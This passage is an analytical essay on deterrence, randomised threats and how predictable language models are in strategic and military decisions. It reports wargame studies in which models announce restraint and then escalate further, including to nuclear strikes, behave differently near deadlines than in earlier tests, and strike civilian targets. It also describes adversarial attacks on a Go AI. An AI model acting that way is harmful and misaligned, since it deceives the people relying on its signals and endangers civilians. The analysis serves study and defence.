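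The harder problem is that carrying out a threat usually hurts the side that made it. Closing the factory won't remove waste already in the river, and it will cost the town a month of wages. If the council waits until after the dumping to decide, it will prefer to relent, and the owners know this. To make the threat believable, the council has to commit itself beforehand by giving up some of its freedom to relent.

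Schelling works out how large such a threat should be when it may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with its size. Perhaps the night manager never saw the notice. Let P be the chance of such a failure, and let π be the probability that the system closes a factory that dumps. On a scale where a clean river is worth 1 to the town and a dirty one 0, let a closure cost Y. The town can then expect

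(1 − P) − P × π × Y

as long as the threat is large enough to deter owners who have understood it. That requires π to be above 1/(1 + X), where X is what the factory loses. With X = 4, this is the same 20% as before.

Let P be 10% and Y be 12. If closure is certain, the town's expected payoff is 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, which is worse than making no threat. If the system closes half of the factories that dump, the expected payoff is 0.3, and if it closes a quarter, 0.6. So a randomised threat can be worth making even when a certain one isn't. Schelling notes that lowering the probability of a penalty has much the same effect as making the penalty smaller. If the council could close the factory for a week instead of a month, it wouldn't need to randomise.

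In this model, the best probability is just above 20%. I would be wary of setting it there in practice, because the threat fails if the owners' estimate is slightly too low. Schelling also warns that the result assumes P doesn't change with the size of the threat. If some owners are harder to deter than others, a larger threat will deter more of them.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

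A lottery of this kind still depends on the council obeying it, and the council may lose its nerve and override the system if the result is "close". Schelling's solution was to create a risk that neither side fully controls, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". War Room, an Army War College publication, traces the idea to a paper he wrote in 1959 at RAND, an American research organisation.

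*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells Thomas Schelling's example of two mountaineers roped together, one of whom wants something from the other. He can't credibly threaten to jump, since the fall would kill them both. But he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip. Each step raises the risk that they will fall without either of them choosing to.

The other climber must know the risk but not the outcome. If he doesn't realise the ground near the edge is loose, he has no reason to give in. If he knew that his partner wasn't going to slip, he could simply wait.

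The same is true of the factory. If the owners know that the system closes half of all dumpers, but not on which occasions, they don't dump. If they get a list of the occasions when it won't close the factory, they dump then and gain an average of 0.5 per opportunity. The council therefore wants the owners to be able to predict the policy but not the draw. It can publish the probability, keep the seed private, and use a cryptographic commitment to prove afterwards that it obeyed each draw.

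The council may know the draw, as long as it cannot change it. This condition is awkward for institutions that want control over their AI systems, because the power to stop a bad decision also lets them call off a threat that would hurt them to carry out. The opponent will count on them doing so. According to a policy roundtable from RJISSF, Schelling's strategy rests on assuming a strong possibility of inadvertent war. A government that persuaded everyone that its forces could never act against its wishes would give up this kind of leverage.

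The risk also has to rise gradually. In another of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. This can work because driving faster makes a crash steadily more likely. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to skid at sixty, the driver would never reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know it. But the driver has to accept some danger to make the threat, because the car may crash before the hitchhiker has had time to comply.

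Uncertainty about whether a rival will attack at all is much less useful. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether each side's fear of what the other fears could multiply a small initial chance of attack. A threat therefore needs an assurance that the opponent will be safe if he complies.

The factory shows how much the assurance matters. Suppose the system sometimes closes it by mistake when it hasn't dumped anything, with probability r. Staying clean is then worth −4r to the owners instead of 0, and the threat deters them only if

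q > 0.2 + 0.8r

To deter dumping, a system that closes a clean factory a quarter of the time has to close a dumping one more than 40% of the time. If it is equally likely to close the factory whether or not the owners dump, no probability is high enough to deter them, because they gain nothing by staying clean.

### The case for seeming mad

An opponent may also believe a threat that would harm the person carrying it out, if he thinks that person doesn't care about the harm. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) starts from the premise that a threat is implausible when carrying it out would be irrational, then lists four ways to make one plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something that he loses if he backs down, make the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. The last method later became known as the "madman theory",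 which people associate with Richard Nixon.

The idea has attractions. Suppose the owners are sure that a sensible mayor would never close the factory, but think there is a 25% chance that this mayor would close it in a rage, however much that hurt the town. They stop dumping. The mayor doesn't have to be mad or give up any control, and if the owners comply, he never has to close anything. The method also looks most promising when carrying out the threat would be most destructive, because that is when a calculating leader is hardest to believe.

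In the calculation, the mayor's advantage comes from the owners' belief that he is likely to close their factories if they dump waste, although people often attribute it to his being unpredictable. He would deter them even better if he flew into a rage every time someone dumped waste, which would make him completely predictable. Closing factories at random would not deter them at all, because dumping would not change their risk of closure.

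Research on real leaders broadly fits this. McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, compared Adolf Hitler, Nikita Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi. She argued that a reputation for madness helps most when a leader seems to have extreme preferences about one issue. An opponent can then work out what will provoke or satisfy him. Her later statistical work found that such a reputation tends to harm deterrence in general, but can help in a crisis under some conditions.

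In *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (2020), Seitz and Talmadge conclude that madman behaviour usually fails, partly because a leader who seems capable of anything cannot convince his target that giving in will bring safety. Schwartz's survey experiments, published in 2023, instead found that such behaviour has benefits abroad but drawbacks at home.

The historical studies can't settle the question because they rely on a small number of unusual leaders, who differed in much besides their apparent sanity. But the studies give little support to erratic behaviour as a general policy. An institution that tried this policy with an AI system would also have to convince the adversary that the system was dangerous while convincing its own staff and auditors that it was reliable, and the institution's safety documents could easily leak.

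### Handing the threat to a machine

In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Schelling's advice is to throw your steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it, so they know you can't swerve. Delegating a threat to a machine could have a similar effect, since the machine will carry out the threat whatever the consequences unless someone has programmed it to take them into account.

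Cash machines that keep a card after three wrong PINs use a mild version of this. A thief can't get the machine to make an exception, so he has little reason to keep guessing. But he also knows that he has two safe guesses, and the machine will keep the card of an owner who has forgotten the PIN.

The Soviet Union built a much more dangerous system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. A person still made the final decision, but probably not one anyone could bargain with.

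Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether removing that person from the decision makes a threat more convincing. They surveyed 800 British citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024 and 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. After answering questions about this vague warning, they read an explicit threat from Putin to launch at least one nuclear weapon. In one version he kept the final decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if it detected the forbidden action. Members of the public saw one version, while MPs saw both in random order.

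The explicit threats were more convincing than the vague one. In the first survey, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. Support also fell for military help that the threat had not ruled out, so stating a clear line did not simply encourage people to support everything short of it. But explicit threats also made Russia seem more dangerous to the public and made the public more willing to raise military spending, which would hurt Russia later.

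Automation had less consistent effects. In the first survey, it raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points compared with an explicit threat that Putin controlled. The share of respondents who strongly opposed crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20%. The second survey dropped a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more credible, but automation no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to cross the line.

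The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% when Putin kept control and 39.1% when the system was automatic, a difference that was not significant. But their support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower under the automatic threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been more cautious because they were less confident in their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, or that they may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The surveys did not test the first explanation, but if it is right, uncertainty about the policy itself can sometimes deter, at least when the worst outcome is nuclear war.

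The text also gave participants an advantage that a real government would lack, by telling them that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automatic version, that the system was on. Unlike a driver who sees a steering wheel lying in the road, a real adversary can't easily tell whether software has a hidden override, and a sensible owner would want one in case of accidents.

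In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it up the chain of command. A fully automatic system would have had nobody to make that judgement. Schelling compares this danger to that of a watchdog biting innocent passers-by as well as trespassers.

In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by about 13 percentage points, slightly more than it raised the perceived chance of a deliberate one. With the factory's payoffs, a 13-point rise in mistaken punishments raises the threshold for deterrence by about 10 points, which would offset most of the 12-point gain from automation. The payoffs in a nuclear crisis are very different, but mistaken attacks would still raise the threshold, because people have less reason to comply with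 a machine that may attack them anyway.

Accidents are also costly for the side that makes the threat. Suppose an automatic threat always persuades the opponent to comply, but goes off by mistake with probability a. If compliance is worth 1 and carrying out the threat costs Y, the threat is worth making only if

(1 − a) − aY > 0, or a < 1/(1 + Y)

The MPs put the chance of accidental use at 28.2% for the automatic system and 26.3% for the one under Putin's control, again not a significant difference. At 28.2%, the threat would be worth making only if the harm to Russia from a nuclear launch were less than about two and a half times the benefit it gained from NATO's restraint. The MPs were guessing about an imaginary system, and the real chance of an accident could be far lower. But even a small chance of nuclear war may be too much. Schwartz and Horowitz say that their results do not suggest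 that states should adopt such systems.

### Language models as nuclear rivals

In Kenneth Payne's King's College London simulation, language models threatened nuclear strikes in nearly every game. The full study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), is relevant to deterrence because the models had to declare an intention separately from choosing an action. It covers 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

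On every turn, each player assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced a signal and privately chose an action. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a hidden score of up to 1,000 and counted a signal as matching an action if their scores were within 50 points of each other. The wins and losses below exclude the three games that models played against themselves, but the signal figures include them.

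| Model | Signals matched | Opponents' ratings of "highly credible" | Open-ended games, won–lost | Deadline games, won–lost | All games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 51% | 6–0 | 2–4 | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 52% | 0–4 | 6–2 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21% | 1–3 | 3–5 | 33% |

Gemini came closest to playing the madman. It described unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns, and it was the only model that deliberately chose strategic nuclear war. Opponents trusted it least, and it won the fewest games. This is weak evidence against the madman theory. Gemini drew 3–3 with GPT-5.2, so its poor record comes from losing five of its six games to Claude. It was also the worst of the three at forecasting its rivals' moves, which could explain the losses just as well.

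Honesty does not explain Claude's success, either. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. But it went further than it had announced 70% of the time at middle levels, which included its first steps into nuclear territory, and 60% of the time at high levels.

A player whose actions never match his signals can still be predictable. If he always escalates by 200 points more than he announces, anyone who notices the pattern can predict his moves perfectly. Claude's rivals could see its recent signals and actions side by side, but Payne reports that they failed to adapt.

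GPT-5.2's games show that being predictable to an opponent helps a system only if the opponent predicts something he wants to avoid. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its rivals learned to predict this and escalated, and it lost all four games against other models. The factory owners might likewise learn that the council never closes a factory.

When a deadline approached, GPT-5.2 escalated much further. The median of its highest escalation scores was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with deadlines. In one game against Gemini, it took a conventional military action on turn 18 and chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes on turn 19. Gemini had forecast a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out.

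The surprise was useful to GPT-5.2 because the game was almost over, so a damaged reputation could do it little harm. In a longer relationship, rivals would remember. The change should also worry any institution considering such a model, since tests without deadlines would have suggested that it was reliably restrained. Under Payne's rules, a simulated accident sometimes raises a nuclear-level action by one to three steps. Here, an accident turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war, which the model had not chosen. An accident also caused GPT-5.2's only other all-out nuclear war.

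Threats rarely worked. Payne counted 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. Claude's threats succeeded 29% of the time and GPT-5.2's 27%, despite the models' very different reputations in open-ended games. The scoring may partly explain this. Territory shifts towards whichever side escalates further, so a player who backs down loses ground, and a threat against cities counts for less until someone has used a nuclear weapon. The models also face nothing like the fear of a real nuclear war.

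It is also unclear how much a signal could deter. One appendix describes signals as the only communication within a turn, but according to another, each side sees the other's signal only on the following turn. If the second is right, a signal can't change the rival's choice on the turn it refers to and can only affect the sender's reputation.

Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories around them. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power. In the games with deadlines, some players read that their government faced destruction, or that only decisive nuclear action could save them. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to those statements as much as to the deadline. Payne thinks the models' consistent behaviour across scenarios points to the deadline, but running the same story with and without a time limit would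 be a better test. The instructions also described one of the two national leaders as unpredictable, so some of the talk about unpredictability may have come from the role, although each model played both leaders.

With so few games, a couple of different results would change the ranking. The study also doesn't report how well opponents could predict each model, which is the figure that matters most here. It gives average forecasting errors of 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini, but these are the errors each model made when predicting its rivals. Gemini's 149 means that it forecast badly, but doesn't measure how hard it was to forecast. Payne has put the code and results online, so someone could group the same forecasts by the model being predicted and find out whether Gemini really was the hardest to predict.

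## Language models: variation that may serve neither purpose

A language model may give two different answers to the same question. The police chief chose the probabilities for his random patrol and kept the seed. An institution that relies on a model's natural variation to be unpredictable has usually done neither, although the two approaches can look alike.

### Twenty answers to one crisis

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth measured how much such advice varies. They gave five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) a briefing on a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. Each model had to recommend a course of action to the American president in its own words. For each model, they collected 20 answers to the same prompt,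 compared every pair, and repeated the exercise 20 times.

They needed a measure that ignores differences of mere wording, and chose one based on BERTScore. This software turns each word or fragment of a text into a list of numbers that depends on its context, matches it with the most similar fragment in the other text, and combines the similarities into a score B, which is higher when the texts are more alike. Twenty answers make 190 pairs, so the inconsistency score is

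(1/190) Σ [1 − B(aᵢ, aⱼ)], summed over all pairs with i < j

To interpret the scores, the researchers altered other texts in known ways. The average score was 0.08 when they swapped words for synonyms, 0.17 when they reordered words and sentences, and 0.37 when they changed the meaning but kept the wording as close as possible. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differ in meaning.

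All five models' answers varied far more than rewording alone would explain, with GPT-4 varying the most and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini the least. One pair of answers from GPT-4 scored 0.73. Both turned to the United Nations, but one withdrew a damaged destroyer and held back further troops, while the other sped up the delivery of automated defences and let crews use flares and sound cannon. The difference would matter to an admiral with ships in the strait. Answers to a follow-up question about how to respond after an American ship misfired and caused Chinese casualties varied less, perhaps because there were fewer sensible options.

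The models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Lowering it made the OpenAI models less inconsistent, but even at 0.2, well below the usual 1, their answers differed by more than texts with similar meanings would. The researchers then set the temperature to 0, which should remove the randomness, and wrote 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning. For most models, the rewording caused about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2. According to the paper's abstract, equivalent rewordings can matter more than random sampling, but the results support this only for larger changes, such as moving the crisis to other countries or giving the model a different role, where different advice may be right.

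Some variation breaks rules that an institution must keep. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three broke the legal rule against targeting civilian objects, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. A commander who knew these figures would pick Gemini, but would still have a system that attacks civilian objects nearly once per conflict on average, at moments the commander can't foresee.

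All of these models are now old. The closest test on newer ones is in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It had eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, choose among fixed options in 151 expert-written scenarios. Changing the country and adding sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts, and each model answered each prompt five times.

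In the crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed on only 43% of prompts. On 24% of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. This share was 13% for Gemini and 42% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Some of this variation will not show up in five runs, because a model that picks a nuclear option 10% of the time gives five non-nuclear answers 59% of the time.

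The benchmark differs from the 2024 experiment because its models picked from a list. The researchers also shuffled the list on every run, so part of the disagreement may come from the order of the options, though the models showed only a mild preference for any position. Even so, the benchmark suggests that newer models still vary on decisions where the difference matters. On whether a country should seek its own nuclear weapons, however, the five answers agreed on 99% of prompts, and nearly all of them advised against it. An institution can easily foresee that advice, and so can anyone else with access to the model.

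### What makes the answers vary

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. It gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. As it approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1, and as it rises, the probabilities become more equal. A random-number generator then picks the token. Anyone with the generator's seed can in principle repeat the choice, but when an institution rents a model, the provider runs the generator, and the institution may never see the seed.

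Wording and context affect the answer differently, because they are part of the input. The context includes everything else the model reads, such as earlier messages, documents and instructions. Even a deadline can matter, as GPT-5.2's late escalation in Payne's simulation suggests. An institution that keeps the exact input can account for this variation afterwards, but the variation is harder to foresee because a commander doesn't know in advance how a staff officer will phrase a question.

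The last source of variation is arithmetic. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the machine adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs billions of such operations.

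Servers change the order of the sums because they save time by processing several customers' requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes a 2025 argument by Horace He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab that the calculation usually gives the same result for the same batch, but a customer's prompt lands in a different batch each time. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference in rounding can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may change. An answer can therefore depend on what other customers asked at the same moment, even at temperature 0.

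Neither the institution nor its adversary normally knows what those strangers asked, so this variation gives the institution no advantage and makes its own system harder to check.

### Making an answer repeatable

As a remedy, Thinking Machines Lab also proposed making each calculation add its numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. This slows the calculations. *CoRun* (2026) reports that it cuts the number of requests a server can handle by up to 74%, so an institution might need almost four times as many machines. *CoRun* proposes scheduling and padding requests to recover the speed, and *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the size and layout of the batches for each installation.

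Another method, LLM-42, lets the server work at full speed, then verifies the output and redoes it where necessary. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need a repeatable answer. That would suit an institution that wants to be able to recompute a decision to freeze an account but doesn't need the covering letter to be repeatable.

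If the calculations are repeatable, a saved seed can serve as a private key, allowing an auditor or a second unit with the same model and input to recompute the model's decision, as they could a random patrol. They also need to run the same software on suitable machines. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two implementations can each be perfectly repeatable and still produce different outputs.

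Repeatability doesn't make a model's answers right or let anyone predict how it will answer a new question. It can also help an adversary, because at temperature 0 there is no seed to keep secret, and anyone with the same model and input can compute the same answer. An institution that makes its model repeatable but wants to surprise an adversary has to keep a seed or part of the input private.

### Probabilities that nobody chose

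A private seed would hide the draw, but the institution would still be drawing from the wrong policy. The warehouse with goods worth 3 behind the first gate and 1 behind the second should guard the first gate three nights in four. Suppose it asks a model to name a gate, and the model's scores happen to give the first gate a probability of 95%. An attacker who knows this goes to the second gate and expects to take 0.95. That is only slightly less than the 1 he would take if the guard never left the first gate, and more than the 0.75 he could expect under the best policy.

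Adjusting the temperature doesn't solve this. If the model answers with a single token, a temperature of T turns odds of 19 to 1 into odds of 19^(1/T) to 1. The warehouse needs odds of 3 to 1, which requires a temperature of about 2.7. But if the next day's briefing leads the model to give the first gate a probability of only 60%, the right temperature is about 0.37. And if the model gives the second gate the higher probability, no temperature will make it choose the first more than half the time.

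Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, saw the effect in a game where one player should choose a certain action 12.5% of the time. When the temperature of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, was raised from 0.25 to 1.5, the model went from choosing that action 28.1% of the time to 31.7%, further from the target. A higher temperature mostly pushes choices towards 50/50, which for the warehouse is worse than no randomness at all.

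A model's answers also vary most where its scores are nearly tied, and those may not be the decisions where surprise is useful. In the nuclear benchmark, 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. Presumably, nobody at DeepSeek had decided that a country in those situations should threaten nuclear war only some of the time.

### Asking a model to toss a coin

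The institution could instead tell the model which probabilities to use. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this, mainly with GPT-4o, in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. When asked to give one of two answers with probabilities of 70% and 30%, the model gave the 70% answer in all 200 attempts. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of attempts, which leaves an observer with at most 0.29 bits of uncertainty, compared with 3.32 bits if all ten numbers were equally likely. From 1 to 100, it chose 42 most often, and when told not to pick 42, it switched to 37.

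Training seems to be part of the cause. Developers first train a model to continue text, then train it further to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues measured the error as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and actual probabilities. For one open model, OLMo-2, the average error rose at each later stage of training, from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 pairs of models before and after this further training, and in every pair the further-trained version chose numbers less evenly. A plausible reason is that training a model to give the preferred answer makes it give that answer more often.

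The models interpret the request correctly. When Jang and colleagues asked them to describe the probabilities instead of making a single draw, their average error fell from 0.52 to 0.03.

Foster repeated the test on six models from 2026 and found similar results. When the two probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely action, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 decisions. Letting the models reason before they answered did not help. When the models were shown their earlier choices and the probabilities were equal, five of the six came close to the right totals by switching actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-decision sequences contained exactly five of each action. An opponent could exploit this switching as easily as the airport schedule that never used the same road twice in a row.

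Foster then gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. They nearly always requested a number and applied it correctly, and their remaining errors were about what chance alone would produce.

A harder test is whether a model will work out the right probabilities itself and then use the tool. In Foster's version of matching pennies, one player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row wants their choices to match, and Column wants to avoid a match. Each cell shows Row's prize, then Column's, in units of a base sum.

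| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Column plays Left with probability q, Top earns Row kq + (1 − q) and Bottom earns q + 2(1 − q). These are equal when q = 1/k. The same calculation for Column shows that Row should play Top half the time, whatever k is. So when k, Row's prize for matching on Top, goes up, only Column's strategy should change, with Column playing Left less often.

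The models did not play this way. With k at 8 and no tool, all six chose Top in at least 95% of their games as Row. People make the same mistake. In an earlier experiment, 96% of the human players chose Top in the same situation. Foster read 48 sampled answers from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5. In every one, the model worked through the equilibrium, almost always correctly, before settling on a single action. In one answer, Gemma noted that it ought to be flipping a coin, then wrote, "But since I have to pick one".

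To measure how much an opponent could gain, Foster split each model's answers to a prompt into two halves, found the opponent's best reply to one half, and tested that reply against the other half. For the three commercial models, each half had only five answers. The table shows how much more the opponent earned than it would have against perfect play, and how often each model used the tool when k was 4 or 8.

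| Model | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool | Games in which the model used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% | 7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% | 94% |

With the tool, an opponent's gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero. Gemma mostly did not use the tool once the prizes were unequal, which is when the model needed it. Nemotron used the tool but chose the wrong probabilities. These gains are calculated for a hypothetical opponent, and Foster leaves open whether real opponents would learn to do as well.

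Institutions' problems are rarely labelled as textbook games, and realistic wording may make things worse. *Failure to Mix* (2025) presented almost the same game as a start-up's decision against a dominant competitor, and models became far less likely to look for the game-theoretic solution.

*String Seed of Thought* (2025) provides some evidence to the contrary. Its method has the model write a random-looking string and derive its choice from that string. Using this method, a model played about evenly at rock, paper, scissors against ten strong programs that could see the full history of both players' moves. However, the game needs only equal probabilities, and the string is no more secret than the sampling that produced it.

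Letting a model write its own randomising code isn't safe either. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Gemini models with a code tool still showed strong biases. Gemini 3 Pro became the most reliable after the researchers told it to take its seed from the clock, but an adversary may be able to guess roughly when the program ran.

Foster recommends prescribing the probabilities where the institution knows them and supplying a randomiser. I would go further and take the draw away from the model. The model can help estimate what each gate is worth, the institution can compute and approve the policy, and a few lines of ordinary software can make the draw from a private seed. The model then cannot skip the randomiser, and the institution can predict and check the result.

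### Rehearsing on the same model

An adversary who can use the same model can study its policy before acting. If the model picks an action half the time, 1,000 trial runs will estimate that probability to within about 3 percentage points. When the model hardly varies, knowing its policy is almost as good as knowing which action it will take. In Foster's game with k at 8 and no tool, two copies of GPT-6 Luna playing Row agreed 95% of the time, and two copies of Gemma 4 agreed 99% of the time. With the tool, agreement between copies of Luna fell to 52%, close to the 50% expected from two players tossing fair coins, because each copy's random numbers were independent of the other's.

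The adversary's copy is rarely exact. The institution may have given its model private instructions, connected it to private data or trained it further on its own records (fine-tuning). Jensen and colleagues warn that any such set-up may behave differently from the models they tested. Changing the input can make a large difference. In their tests, the share of nuclear answers, averaged over the models, was 31% when the country seeking advice was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States.

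Keeping a model's instructions private makes its decisions harder to predict only to the extent that the instructions affect those decisions. Suppose an adversary knows that a bank uses one of two instructions, each equally likely. Under one, the model blocks a certain kind of payment 95% of the time, and under the other, 10% of the time. The bank knows which instruction it uses, so its uncertainty about whether the model will block the next such payment averages 0.38 bits across the two instructions. The adversary's uncertainty is almost exactly 1 bit. If the model blocked 95% of these payments under both instructions, the adversary could predict its decisions as well as the bank could.

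Instructions also tend to stay in place for months. In this example, a fraudster who sees one payment blocked can be 90% sure which instruction is in force, so his second attempt will be much better informed. Fine-tuning has the same weakness if the adversary can watch its results. A seed avoids this problem because the software uses it to make a fresh draw each time.

A decision that follows private data too closely can also reveal that data. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) had language models play Liar's Poker, in which players bid on the digits in everyone's hands while seeing only their own. The models played deterministically, and one model's bids tracked its hand so closely that the next player gained an advantage. Similarly, if a border agency's system opened containers strictly according to a secret watch list, smugglers would learn a good deal about the list from which containers were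 opened.

Foster's results show another way to use a private input. When k is 2, a player has no reason to favour either action, and Gemma 4, playing Row with reasoning but no tool, chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 games. If an institution secretly shuffled the order, the model's choice would be as random as a fair coin toss. But the habit faded once the prizes favoured one action, so the shuffle would stop working in those games, and tossing the coin in software is more dependable.

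The institution can test more accurately than the adversary because it can run the exact system with the real instructions and data. It gets that advantage only if it tests the whole system, since published results for the model alone are a poor substitute and the adversary has read them too.

### Finding the input that fails

Some adversaries can exploit a system without predicting its ordinary behaviour, by finding one situation in which it reliably goes wrong. KataGo, a freely available program, plays the board game Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it, and that program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

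Human amateurs could easily beat the attacker. It beat KataGo by steering it into positions that KataGo misjudged. Usually it let KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring while KataGo still rated the ring as safe. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs without computer help. The trick also worked on other Go programs that the attacker had never trained against.

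KataGo's developers had access to everything the attackers had, including the program itself, so they could have run the same search. The attackers' advantage came from effort, not secret information. KataGo's enormous record of strong play did not reveal the flaw, because ordinary opponents seldom set this trap. Choosing moves with some randomness would probably not have prevented the losses either, because KataGo was misjudging the position.

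A later paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024), tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

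Go gives an attacker unusually good conditions, because he can practise against an exact copy as often as he likes and every game ends with a clear result. Someone attacking a bank's system has to guess at its instructions and data, may get only a few attempts before the bank notices, and often can't tell why an attempt failed. Keeping the set-up private therefore offers real protection. But the attack's success against other Go programs is a reason not to rely on privacy too heavily, because systems built in similar ways can share a fault, including systems the attacker has never seen.

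A shared fault is also more useful to an attacker than an individual's mistake. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that an AI system may be less biased than people and still cause trouble, because it repeats one bias at scale, whereas people's biases differ. A smuggler who learns how to get a container past one tired inspector has to start again with the next, but if every port uses the same model, he can use the same method at all of them. The institution's best chance is to search its own full system for the fault before he finds it.

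## Why the two are hard to measure separately

Two towns each have four sectors and one patrol car. In the first, the chief's software uses a seed he keeps to pick a sector every morning. In the second, the chief asks a rented language model to name a sector, and the provider runs the random-number generator. Suppose this model, unlike most, names all four equally often. A tester who asks each system for 1,000 sectors will get each sector about 250 times from either one and report 2 bits of uncertainty for both.

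Yet the first chief can foresee every patrol, while the second can't foresee any. The tester's figure measures how widely the choices spread, regardless of what anyone knew beforehand, so it would stay the same even if a burglar stole the seed and used it to predict the patrols.

| Who holds the seed | Chief's uncertainty | Burglar's uncertainty | Spread that the tester measures |
|---|---|---|---|
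| Only the chief | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Neither | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Both | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Only the burglar | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

A tester who can set the seed can check whether it controls the patrol by using the same seed twice and seeing whether the car gets the same sector. There is no such simple test of how well a burglar could predict the patrol, because the tester would have to know what the burglar knows and how well he uses it. Scores for how much models' advice varies in a military crisis don't account for what an opponent knows or how well he uses it either, even when researchers carefully filter out differences in wording.

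### Forecasting the decisions

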